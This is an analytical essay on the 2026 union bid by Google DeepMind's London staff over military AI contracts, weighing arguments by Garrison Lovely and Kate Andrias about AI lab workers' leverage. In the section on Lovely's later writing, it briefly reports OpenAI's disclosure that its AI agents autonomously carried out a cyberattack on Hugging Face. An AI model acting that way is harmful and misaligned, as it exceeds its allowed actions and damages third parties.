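# The DeepMind union bid and the bargaining power of AI lab staff

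## The DeepMind union bid and the terms of the debate

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. It makes Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 it had about 6,000 employees at its London headquarters and other offices in Europe and North America.

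In May 2026 two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union, asked Google to recognise them as the representatives of DeepMind's London staff. The main grievance behind the request was the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. This was the first time staff at a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) had sought union recognition, according to *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions.

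Two writers soon drew broader lessons from the bid. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that researchers and engineers at AI labs are almost irreplaceable for now, which gives them real influence over matters such as military contracts. Lovely expects them to lose that power once AI systems can do AI research themselves, and urges them to think about how to use it while they have it. In the New York Times essay *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (2026), Kate Andrias, a professor of labour law at Columbia, argues that the people who build AI see its risks before regulators do and should have a say in its direction. Andrias thinks they are costly enough to replace that they could win that say by organising, although American labour law makes this seriously difficult.

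Both writers call this power leverage, meaning the ability to make an employer change course because refusing would harm it more than agreeing. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who understands it in much the same way. The researcher told Fortune that staff have never had very direct power, and that they instead point out a problem and make a controversial project more burdensome until it is no longer worth continuing.

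### Unions, recognition and collective bargaining

A trade union is an organisation that workers join to deal with employers together. British workers may join one whether or not their employer approves, but their membership does not oblige the employer to negotiate. The union first needs recognition, which means the employer accepts that the union bargains for a particular group of staff, called the bargaining unit. In collective bargaining, the union and the employer then negotiate terms for everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union.

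An employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order a ballot and impose recognition. Another public body, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), mediates between the two sides but cannot force them to agree.

Recognition would require Google to negotiate with the unions on certain subjects, but it would not give them a veto over the company's contracts. The two sides disagree about which subjects Google would have to negotiate.

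### From the dropped pledge to the Pentagon deal

The dispute inside DeepMind began more than a year before the Pentagon contract that brought it into the news. In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google then published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan reports that the company removed this commitment from its public website in February 2025.

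Hassabis defended the change in an interview with Time, which Lovely quotes. When the journalist asked whether it was a compromise made to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. He added that nobody could take it for granted anymore that democratic values would win, and concluded that the company needed to work with governments.

Many staff disagreed. An unnamed DeepMind employee writes in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that much of the interest in organising dates from this episode. The employee says Google dropped the pledge without any input from DeepMind's own safety and responsibility team, then ignored a petition against the change from several hundred employees. Staff were already uneasy about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The same employee writes that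 a whistleblower at Google's cloud business revealed in 2025 that the Israeli military was using Gemini to analyse drone footage. Another employee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, says management responded that the military used the technology only for administrative purposes. That employee rejected this defence because reducing administrative costs also reduces the cost of fighting a war.

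Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Google was by then negotiating its own Pentagon contract. In April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to turn down all classified work. They reasoned that no narrower rule could guarantee that Google's AI would stay out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

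Google signed the agreement regardless in late April. It lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini inside classified military networks for "any lawful purpose", a phrase that critics told Fortune leaves few enforceable limits. Buaras reports in *UK DeepMind staff vote to unionise over growing US military AI ties* that the Pentagon announced on 1 May that it had such agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

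### The recognition request and Google's answer

The letter requesting recognition went to management on 5 May. It gave Google ten working days to recognise the CWU and Unite voluntarily or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated negotiations. If Google did neither, the unions would start the legal process. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, said he hoped they would not need it.

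Google replied by letter on 19 May, the tenth working day, rejecting voluntary recognition but offering to continue discussions through Acas. The CWU's press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), welcomed an offer to engage and put the refusal in a subordinate clause, while the news agencies led with the refusal. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told AFP, in a story published by Alliance News as *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), that meeting through Acas was "a standard next step". That seems a fairer account of how much Google had conceded than the union's.

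In May the CWU expected a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months", but it had still not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) published *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Steinhorn describes the ballot as imminent and reports that the organisers hope for a turnout above half. If 1,200 people are eligible and exactly half of them vote, 301 votes would make a majority. Steinhorn also reports that management first told staff that unions were undemocratic, and later argued that employees may legally negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. This is the organisers' version of what management said, since Steinhorn's sources were two union supporters on the staff and a former researcher who had taken part in the campaign. The legal argument, at least, fits the company's public position.

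At the start of November Google agreed to let Prospect, a union with no part in the DeepMind request, recruit at its UK offices, including those at King's Cross in London. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, explains that a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces. The agreement gave Prospect access to staff, but it did not advance the DeepMind bid, because neither Prospect, the CWU nor Unite gained recognition.

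### Who voted, and who did not

The CWU's members at DeepMind, who belong to its technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), voted on whether to seek voluntary recognition, and 98% were in favour. The CWU dates this vote to early May. Employees outside the union had no say in it, and the 98% does not include any vote by members of Unite. Much of the coverage in May described the vote too broadly, saying that DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionise. Lovely wrote this too, and Andrias wrote that they had "decided to unionize".

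Google told Fortune that "there has been no vote to unionize". The company meant a vote of the whole workforce, and none had taken place in May or by 1 December, so its statement does not contradict the union's figure.

It is impossible to say how much support the 98% represents, because the CWU's statement gives neither the number of members nor the turnout, and the reports by Nolan, Computer Weekly and Steinhorn do not supply them. The union's spokesperson mentioned "unprecedented numbers" of employees joining in the preceding months, and the employee who wrote for ZNetwork mentioned "a significant number" of members. A near-unanimous result would also be expected, since people who join a union during a campaign for recognition nearly always want recognition. The vote shows that the members were united, but it does not measure support among other staff.

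The size of the whole group is clearer, though the figures vary a little. Nolan gives around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, the CWU gives over 1,000, and Steinhorn gives 1,200. Hiring between May and December or rounding might explain the difference. On any of these figures, the bargaining unit would contain about a sixth to a fifth of DeepMind's employees worldwide. It would exclude DeepMind's researchers in California and the rest of Google, including most of the offices that the 600 signatures in April could have come from.

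### What the staff want

The published demands come to five:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and by the US military;
- a restored commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project;
- negotiations over any use of AI that affects staff's own roles, workloads or job security, with assurances about redundancies that result from automation.

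Computer Weekly lists all of these except the one about jobs, which appears in ZNetwork and in The Verge Today (2026).

The exact wording of the weapons commitment matters, and it differs between reports. The 2018 pledge ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that breaks international norms. The version in The Verge Today is much broader and covers any "weapons, technologies, or contracts that harm or surveil people". A third version, which Lovely quotes from The Guardian, covers only technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". Gemini is a general-purpose model without such a primary purpose, so Google could probably sign the third version and keep its Pentagon contract, but it could hardly do so with the version in The Verge Today.

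Google could also grant the right of refusal without losing a customer, so it is perhaps the easiest demand to win. But it may protect engineers less than it seems to. The ZNetwork article concedes that modern models generalise well beyond the setting they were trained for, so engineers can contribute to a military system without intending to. An engineer who declines to work on a targeting project but spends the year making Gemini better at reading images may still have contributed to the targeting. The article concludes that protection has to come through agreements about how the company uses the work.

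Google agreed to an independent ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind in 2014. Lovely writes that the board met in 2015 and never again. In asking for an ethics body now, the staff are in effect asking for a promise that somebody can enforce.

The organisers have also discussed what to do if Google says no. Besides protests, they have considered what they call research strikes, in which staff would withhold work they expect to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but carry on with minor updates so that managers did not notice.

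### Where the disagreement lies

The staff want a say over what Google builds and who may use it. Hardly any of their demands concern pay, hours or holiday, the three subjects Google's spokesperson named when the company declined to bargain. The staff believe they are valuable enough to get that say, and whether they are right depends on five questions.

- How hard are lab staff to replace? Steinhorn's interviewees say that losing researchers is a major worry for DeepMind's managers and that the company has made no layoffs in years. Current and former Google employees had earlier told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs across the technology sector had weakened their position since 2018.
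- How long will that last? The labs are working towards automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, with little or no human labour. DeepMind's organisers give this as a reason to unionise now.
- What does the law let a union demand? If Google is right that bargaining stops at terms such as hours and holiday, the unions could win the ballot and still have no legal means of making the company discuss the Pentagon.
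- What has staff pressure achieved so far? Google let the Maven contract lapse after the protests of 2018. It signed the classified deal in 2026 over the objections of more than 600 employees.
- Will staff act together? One researcher who resigns is a cost that Google can bear, and a few dozen union members may be too. The organisers need most of an office of 1,200 people, many of them very well paid, to want the same thing and to take some risk for it.

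## Garrison Lovely's argument that staff power is near its peak

Lovely is a journalist who runs a newsletter about the AI industry. Lovely published *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* on 8 May 2026, three days after the unions' letter went to DeepMind's management. The post is half news report and half polemic, and he never sets the argument out in order. It comes to seven steps:

1. Lab staff are, for now, irreplaceable in training more capable AI models, which Lovely calls the most economically significant process in the world.
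2. While no legislation constrains the labs, the labour of their staff is one of the main means of influencing what they do.
3. AI companies make voluntary promises and nearly always abandon them once they conflict with material interests.
4. Protests and open letters worked on Google in the past and no longer do.
5. Staff therefore have to "make capitulation cost more than resistance".
6. Automated AI research will let the companies use computer chips in place of researchers. The researchers will lose their leverage first, and everyone else will lose theirs afterwards.
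7. Lab staff should therefore work out what to do with their leverage while they still have it.

Lovely is referring to executives' capitulation to the Pentagon. He thinks executives do whatever they expect to maximise shareholder value, because those who don't eventually lose their jobs. On that view, appeals to conscience achieve little, and staff can change a decision only by changing its expected effect on shareholder value. His example is Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US constitution that limits searches. Lovely writes that Dean has stayed silent about the government's use of Google's own technology.

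Most of the evidence in the post concerns broken promises, and nearly all of that evidence is about DeepMind.

### DeepMind's promises on ethics and military use

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, although Facebook would have paid them about twice as much. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, writes that they doubted Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns. Zuckerberg would not accept a contract clause that put DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board. As conditions of the sale, Google guaranteed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built. AGI is a hypothetical system that could match people at most kinds of mental work.

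The board included Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to human survival. It met once, in 2015.

Two years later the founders tried to break away. According to a New York Times account that Lovely quotes, rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google responded by raising salaries and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

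The case of DeepMind's founders in 2017 is the closest thing in the post to a test of Lovely's theory, and it only half supports him. They were probably among the hardest people at Google to replace, and the company paid to keep them. But they had wanted control over their technology, and they settled for money. Lovely notes elsewhere in the post that big technology companies have mostly kept unions out with generous pay and benefits. He expects organising to become more attractive as executives drift away from the views of their staff. He may be right, but the founders had the strongest views in 2017 and still accepted the money.

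In 2018 DeepMind, its three founders and Elon Musk were the first signatories listed on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The signatories affirmed that nobody should ever let a machine decide to kill a person. Late in 2023 a DeepMind researcher wrote to Lovely that staff did not talk about long-term risk in the office. The researcher said Google was more focused on building the technology and on safety "in the sense of legality and offensiveness".

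Lovely estimates that the promise on military use lasted about a decade. Time reported in April 2024 that Google was providing cloud computing to Israel's military. In early 2025, Hassabis and another Google executive announced a new AI policy without the section that had ruled out applications "likely to cause harm". Hassabis cited geopolitical uncertainty and the need to work with governments. Lovely accepts that this may have been a sincere change of heart, but he also suggests that Hassabis may have given up a principle to remain one of the people who decide how AI develops. The difference hardly matters to the staff, because the promise failed to bind the company in either case.

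Apart from the researcher's message, this history is second-hand. Lovely relies on Metz for the rival bids, the New York Times for 2017 and Time for 2024 and 2025. He paraphrases the two conditions of sale, but their exact wording matters. A guarantee about DeepMind's technology would not obviously cover Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with Israel. It would be much harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's use of Gemini, DeepMind's own model. The 2018 letter is weaker evidence, because it concerned machines that decide to kill, and Lovely does not show that Google has built one.

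The ethics board is also a poor example of his rule that companies drop promises when keeping them becomes burdensome, because he names no burden that a second meeting would have placed on Google. The board may have lapsed simply because nobody with the power to insist on it did so. That is arguably a better argument for a union than his, since a recognised union is permanent and has reason to complain when nothing happens.

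Lovely says one could tell a version of this story about any AI company, though he tells only DeepMind's. He names an exception, Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. One exception does not refute a tendency, but Anthropic's executives chose to refuse even though it was costly, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that executives predictably follow shareholder value.

### How well he supports the other steps

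The claim that letters and protests have stopped working has decent support, at least for military contracts at Google. The company let Project Maven lapse in 2019 after staff objected, but in 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against its Israeli contract. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The letter from more than 600 Google employees followed, but Google and OpenAI both signed classified deals anyway.

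Lovely's later writing complicates this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a post of 10 September, Lovely says he believes OpenAI was relatively open about the attack because hiding it would have turned its employees against it, but he cites no source inside the company. If he is right, OpenAI's staff influenced their employer without a union or a strike, and perhaps without asking for anything.

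The rest of that post concerns Leading the Future, a political fund that spends millions against election candidates who try to regulate AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million. According to one employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed the company's head of global affairs about the fund at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the fund, but the staff perhaps won little beyond that. Transformer also reports that one of the fund's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which OpenAI denies.

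Lovely thinks OpenAI's leaders distance themselves from the fund partly so that employees will not feel responsible for it. This is a problem for his argument, because staff can make a decision harder for their employer to carry out only if they know about it and blame the employer for it. A company may find it easier to influence what staff believe than to change what it does.

The September post supports the claim that legislation is absent, which the May post merely asserts, and the industry is spending money to keep it absent. The May post better explains why the absence matters. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees that the Pentagon can legally buy private data about Americans, including records of their movements, and use AI to build profiles of them. According to Amodei, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept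 Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is only one side's account of the negotiation, but it gives a concrete example of a company's contract setting a limit that the law did not.

Lovely gives little evidence that lab staff are irreplaceable. In the post he mentions only that they can command "billion-dollar compensation packages", which can go to only a few people, while the bargaining unit at DeepMind would contain a thousand or more. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that a union was a way of "restoring that leverage", through a seat in ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment or on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. People who want to restore their leverage presumably do not think it is near its peak. Both views could be correct if Lovely means the few researchers whom the labs bid for and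 the Google employees mean everyone else. In September he more mildly called AI researchers "scarce". Scarcity is enough for his argument, because staff have leverage if losing them would be expensive for their employer.

Lovely does not estimate how much Google would lose by keeping the Pentagon deal or by refusing it, so it is unclear whether staff could make keeping it the worse option. The research strikes that the DeepMind organisers have considered would not help much if they stayed hidden, because a slowdown that managers never noticed would set Google back somewhat without giving it any reason to drop a contract. The organisers would have to make the threat public, even if individual strikers stayed anonymous.

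He also gives no evidence about who will lose leverage first. He assumes that the labs will automate their own researchers and then everybody else. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, opens with a software engineer whose company has adopted an "AI-first approach". Whenever a problem is difficult, someone in the office asks why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's model. He still has his job but feels "more or less fungible". This is one anecdote, but ordinary programmers may well lose their bargaining power before the people who build the tools. Lab staff would then be among the last workers with leverage, so how they used it would matter more, but they would have less reason to use it soon.

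### What Lovely concedes

Lovely thinks lab staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but he does not expect them to turn those employers away from full automation, which is what the companies want most. He reasons that a military contract is a small part of a large company's business, so staff might make it more trouble than it is worth. They could hardly do the same to a project that its backers expect to replace most human labour.

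His other concession is about timing. In May there was growing talk that AI systems might fully automate AI research before the end of the year. Lovely thought it would take longer but gave no date, so he leaves open how near the peak is. This matters to the organisers because lab staff can build a union slowly if they have ten years, but if they have only two, a long dispute over recognition could use up much of that time.

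Lovely does not discuss whether concessions last once the leverage that won them is gone. In 2014, two rich companies were bidding for DeepMind, and its founders used that very strong position to get two guarantees. By Lovely's own account, neither survived. Anything lab staff win in 2026 could also be lost once their employer no longer needs them, unless somebody outside the company can enforce it. Because this history is a good reason to distrust Google's promises, it is an equally good reason not to strike for another one.

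### If a rival takes the contract

Lovely himself raises the objection that if Google pulled out, OpenAI or SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, could supply the Pentagon instead. He replies that staff at those companies also have leverage, and may not want their work to help build a surveillance state they would have to live in. He also thinks there is "immense power in examples and precedents".

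The first reply would require a great deal of organising. Lovely lists seven companies with classified agreements: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and an AI developer called Reflection. The Pentagon could manage with fewer than seven, so staff would have to organise at most of them. As of May, only DeepMind's staff had sought union recognition at a frontier lab. Lovely's own account of Project Maven is also discouraging, because the data analysis company Palantir took over the work when Google left. The Pentagon later used Anthropic's models in classified settings through Maven.

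Lovely's point about the power of example has more support. One DeepMind worker told The Guardian that the Trump administration's feud with Anthropic was a sign that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner". So Anthropic's refusal did help persuade DeepMind staff to organise, although it did not stop Google from signing.

The post also contains evidence for a stronger reply, which Lovely does not make. After the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the hacking abilities of Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, made federal agencies more dependent on the company than ever, and the two sides were reportedly trying to settle their dispute. A rival can fill the gap only if its model is good enough. Refusal therefore hurts the government most when it comes from the leading lab, whose staff would have more influence than staff at any other lab.

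### From a pause button to stopping

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including cofounders of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely welcomes the statement but says it does not go far enough. He describes it as a request for a pause button, which was his own main recommendation for most of the time he was writing his book. He gave it up because he decided that its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. He objects to the companies' aim of replacing human labour, which a pause button would leave in place.

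The statement is consistent with what he conceded in May. The signatories asked a government to prepare for slowing automated AI research, but they did not tell their employers they would stop working on it.

His book *Obsolete* came out in September 2026. In an excerpt published in April with *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he argues that people should think of AGI as a machine that produces labour, and pay less attention to whether it resembles a mind. Earlier automation replaced workers with capital only up to a point. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit, and the gains would go to those who own capital. He notes that OpenAI itself defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", so the company would not deny the ambition he attributes to it.

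The same post explains why he doubts that better engineering would be enough. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting a system to do what people want, and sometimes the problem of wanting the right things. Lovely adds two more problems, which are that companies in an unregulated market will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and that fear of foreign rivals drives governments into the same race. Lab staff might have some influence over the companies if they organised across several of them, but it is hard to see what a union in London could do about the race between governments.

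Lovely wants as many people as possible across society to organise and lobby for an end to the project. Jacobin notes that he treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy rather than describing it from workers' perspective. Lovely finds some encouragement in the odd alliances AI has produced, such as the nationalist strategist Steve Bannon agreeing with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

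Lovely writes that he first had to convince himself that stopping was possible. The Nuclear Freeze, the American campaign of the 1980s for a halt to new nuclear weapons, helped persuade him, and he credits it with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. The Freeze was a mass movement of voters and did not depend on weapons scientists withholding their work. If it is the right precedent, lab staff have a smaller part to play than the title of his May post suggests, and they may do more by telling the public what they know than by striking. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lovely reports that the message drew more than 100 million views on X in a day. No open letter from lab staff had reached the public on that scale, but Coxon gave up any leverage inside Anthropic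 by resigning.

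## Kate Andrias's argument that AI workers can protect the public

The New York Times published Andrias's essay on 18 May 2026, the day before Google turned down the DeepMind unions' request for voluntary recognition. Andrias thinks American tech workers have more bargaining power than they realise, whereas Lovely thinks lab staff will soon lose theirs. Andrias wants tech workers to use their power for the public's benefit as well as their own.

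Andrias argues that the people who build AI can see its risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can, and that they are expensive to hire and train, and difficult to replace. She says their belief that technology should benefit society often ties them to their employers, but can also lead them to organise when an employer betrays that belief. She also argues that American labour law makes organising exceedingly difficult.

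Andrias has a stake in unions doing well. She directs the Columbia Labor Lab, which works with unions to rebuild workers' economic and political power, according to Incite at Columbia University. Her essay is a short piece of advocacy that doesn't fully support its claims, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

### What the people building AI can see

Engineers may well understand their own systems better than the officials who try to regulate them, but Andrias gives no case in which staff spotted a danger that regulators had missed. Her main examples are the campaign against Project Maven and the April letter to Sundar Pichai. Both concern contracts, and staff do not need to understand machine learning to object to a customer.

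She could have used the whistleblower at Google's cloud business, who did know something important about Israel's use of Gemini that the public didn't.

Her argument is harder to apply to classified work, because most of the engineers who built Gemini presumably cannot see what the Pentagon does with it inside a secret network. They may know the model's capabilities better than anyone and still have to learn from the news how it was used. The staff who signed the April letter seem to have understood this, since they asked Google to refuse all classified work rather than proposing to monitor it.

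On 26 May, a week after Andrias's essay, the New York Times ran another opinion piece, *Progressives Are Listening to the Wrong People on A.I.* It urges progressives in Washington to listen to developers, engineers, analysts and small business owners, and to support tech workers who pressure their companies. Its reasoning is close to Andrias's, but she describes workers who are "increasingly alarmed by what they are building", while the later piece describes "clearheaded" people who use AI every day and know its benefits and limits. Perhaps both descriptions are accurate, since people who train frontier models and people who use them at work are mostly different people. Politicians who want to listen to tech workers would therefore have to decide which of them to listen to.

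### Professional ideals and the research behind them

Andrias says "recent research" suggests that tech culture can help workers organise, though she accepts some of the usual explanation that this culture is why tech unions are scarce. According to that explanation, tech workers see themselves as professionals on the same side as management, believe in the company's mission, and are paid well. But someone who chose a career in technology to do good may feel betrayed when their employer builds targeting systems for drones.

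Andrias does not name the research, but her description closely fits *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025). Emily Mazo, like Andrias, is at Columbia. *Unlikely Organizers* distinguishes social activism, which concerns what a company does in the world, such as its government contracts, from labour activism, which concerns "bread-and-butter" issues at work. Using a dataset they built themselves, the researchers found that social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They think this happens because protesting together creates solidarity among employees and brings them into conflict with management.

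The time lag makes the finding more convincing than a simple correlation would be, but it doesn't rule out that some companies just employ more outspoken people, who protest about a contract one year and their pay the next.

Mazo's account of the history is also gloomier than Andrias's. Andrias writes that the Maven campaign worked and taught employees across the industry that they had real power. Mazo told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, that workers who protested on social issues before 2019 had mostly faced retaliation or been ignored, and concluded that their bosses did not share their goals. So between 2019 and 2022, by Mazo's account, they turned to matters such as pay transparency and unions.

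If that is right, ideals may help create a union that then spends its time on other things. Dan Freedman, a Google software engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that his union was concentrating on job security. Once the company had settled how it would handle jobs, he said, "we can start making more powerful demands". The DeepMind staff have instead put military contracts first. The study gives some reason to expect that they will organise successfully, but much less to expect that their union will keep those priorities.

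### How few American tech workers belong to a union

Andrias says tech organising "has not scaled", and she gives three figures to show it. All three hold up against official data or polling.

- She puts union membership in the American private sector at 6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) gives 5.9% for 2025, the same as in 2024. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* gives 16.5% for 1983.
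- She puts it at 1.3% in professional and technical services. The Bureau's figure is also 1.3%, or 154,000 members among 11.9 million workers.
- She writes that nearly 70% of Americans approve of unions. The latest poll when she wrote, which Gallup (2026) lists in its record of past results, had found 68% in August 2025.

Andrias's 1.3% figure is accurate but only a rough guide to union membership among tech workers. It covers professional and technical services, which include law firms, accountants and vets but not search engines. Those are officially classified under information, where 6.6% of workers are union members. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts by occupation, which seems closer to what Andrias means, and the rate in computer and mathematical jobs was 3.7%. Her point holds at any of these rates, and the rate among programmers at private companies is probably lower than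 3.7%, because that figure includes people who work for governments and public universities, where unions are much stronger.

The approval figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Approval had risen to 71% by August 2026, a rise within the poll's four-point margin of error. Gallup also asked whether unions should have more influence than they have today, and 47% said yes. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) notes that a majority of Republicans now approve of unions, but only 19% of them want unions to be more powerful. Approval has not led to more organising either. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026) that union filings have been falling.

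In the poll, 73% of people in households earning over $100,000 and 75% of college graduates approved of unions. This supports Andrias against the cultural explanation because it suggests that well-paid professionals don't dislike unions in general, though they might still think unions are for other people.

Her examples of progress are also small, and none is a union of lab staff that bargains with a frontier AI lab. The Google workers in Pittsburgh who voted to unionise in 2019 worked for a contractor, HCL Technologies. Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site. The Alphabet Workers Union began in 2021 with a small minority of Google's staff and no right to bargain for the rest. The New York Times Tech Guild, one of the two largest tech unions in the United States, has just over 700 members, according to Bansal. DeepMind's London staff, at 1,000 or more, would form a bigger group.

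### No deadline and no particular law

Andrias does not discuss automated AI research or say when it will be too late to organise. She comes closest when she lists employers "harvesting workers' expertise to train their replacements" among the reasons tech workers feel betrayed. She treats this only as a grievance, but if employers can do it, those workers may not stay difficult to replace for long.

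The omission matters because the route Andrias recommends is slow. She says American employers can delay union recognition for months or years with legal challenges, which could be too long if Lovely is right about timing. But if lab staff stay valuable for another twenty years, Andrias's patience would be sensible, and Lovely's urgency might push them into a fight before they had enough support to win.

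Lovely wants to stop the push to automate all human work, whereas Andrias assumes that companies will go on building AI. She objects that executives and investors make the decisions alone, and she wants workers to share in them.

Andrias does not propose any particular regulation, such as a ban on autonomous weapons or a limit on surveillance. She spends several paragraphs on the failures of labour law but does not say how Congress should change it. Mazo, by contrast, told Bansal that laws against the military use of AI and against replacing workers through automation would meet the demands of staff at DeepMind and Meta. She added that lawmakers could go further and require companies to give elected worker representatives seats on their boards.

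Lovely would presumably object that giving workers a say achieves little unless executives lose something by ignoring them. Andrias would probably agree, since her main precedent is a pair of strikes.

### Sectoral bargaining and countervailing power

Behind the essay are about ten years of scholarship on why American unions are weak and how law could strengthen them.

Most American unions negotiate with one employer at a time, often for a single workplace. In sectoral bargaining, which is common in much of Western Europe, one agreement sets terms for a whole industry. Rivals cannot undercut an employer that raises wages under such an agreement, because they have to raise wages too. In *The New Labor Law*, a 2016 Yale Law Journal article, Andrias argued that campaigns by low-paid American workers were already moving towards sectoral bargaining. One of her examples was fast food in New York,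 where the state appointed a board with members from business, labour and the public. The board recommended a minimum wage of $15 for workers at fast-food chains, and the state adopted it although hardly any of those workers had a union contract.

Little of this appears in the Times essay. Andrias notes that American law requires employers to bargain only with their own employees, which she says suits AI especially badly because so many firms help make it. She mentions contractors, cloud workers, content moderators and data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from. Lovely's argument applies to few annotators because it depends on staff being nearly irreplaceable. An industry-wide agreement could still cover them, but a union of DeepMind's London staff could not.

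Sectoral bargaining would also address the objection that a rival will take any contract Google gives up. If one agreement bound all seven companies with classified contracts, the Pentagon could not replace one of them with another. Andrias does not make this argument, and such an agreement would be very hard to reach in practice because the United States has no general system of sectoral bargaining and the European versions deal mainly with pay and conditions.

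Her work with Benjamin Sachs, a professor of labour law at Harvard, is about politics more than wages. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), Andrias and Sachs start from the problem that wealthy people and companies have too much influence over government. In *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, a summary of the article, they say the usual remedies, such as limits on campaign money and better protection of voting rights, do not go far enough. They want the law to help people with lower incomes build organisations strong enough to oppose the wealthy, which is what they mean by countervailing power. Unions are their main model, and they draw lessons from labour law's failures as well as its successes.

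This explains why Andrias thinks a dispute between Google and its engineers concerns everyone. She regards a union as a political institution as well as a means of raising pay. But the theory is about the poor and the working class, and lab staff are among the best-paid employees in the world. They might oppose their executives over the Pentagon and still side with them over taxes or the pace of automation. Fisk already extends the idea to tech companies in *The Once and Future Countervailing Power of Labor*, a response to the article. She mentions Facebook staff who were angry that the company would not act on false and hateful posts by President Trump, as well as shoppers for the grocery service Instacart.

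In a later article, *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing*, Sachs and Andrias (2024) observe that laws to help movements organise can pass only if a movement already has the power to get them passed. This circle looks hard to break at the moment because Congress has repeatedly blocked unions' main priorities, as Axios reports. Lab staff may be a partial exception. Their power comes from how much losing them would hurt a company, so they could win something before the law improves. That would be a good reason for a labour lawyer to take an interest in such highly paid workers, though Andrias doesn't give it in the essay.

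### What Hollywood's writers and actors won

Andrias's main evidence that such leverage can work is the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for 118. Andrias says they won rules on how studios could use "scripts, voices and likenesses".

That is right about voices and likenesses. The actors' agreement requires studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them, and to pay for its use. Studios must also notify the union and bargain if they want to use a wholly synthetic performer instead of a human.

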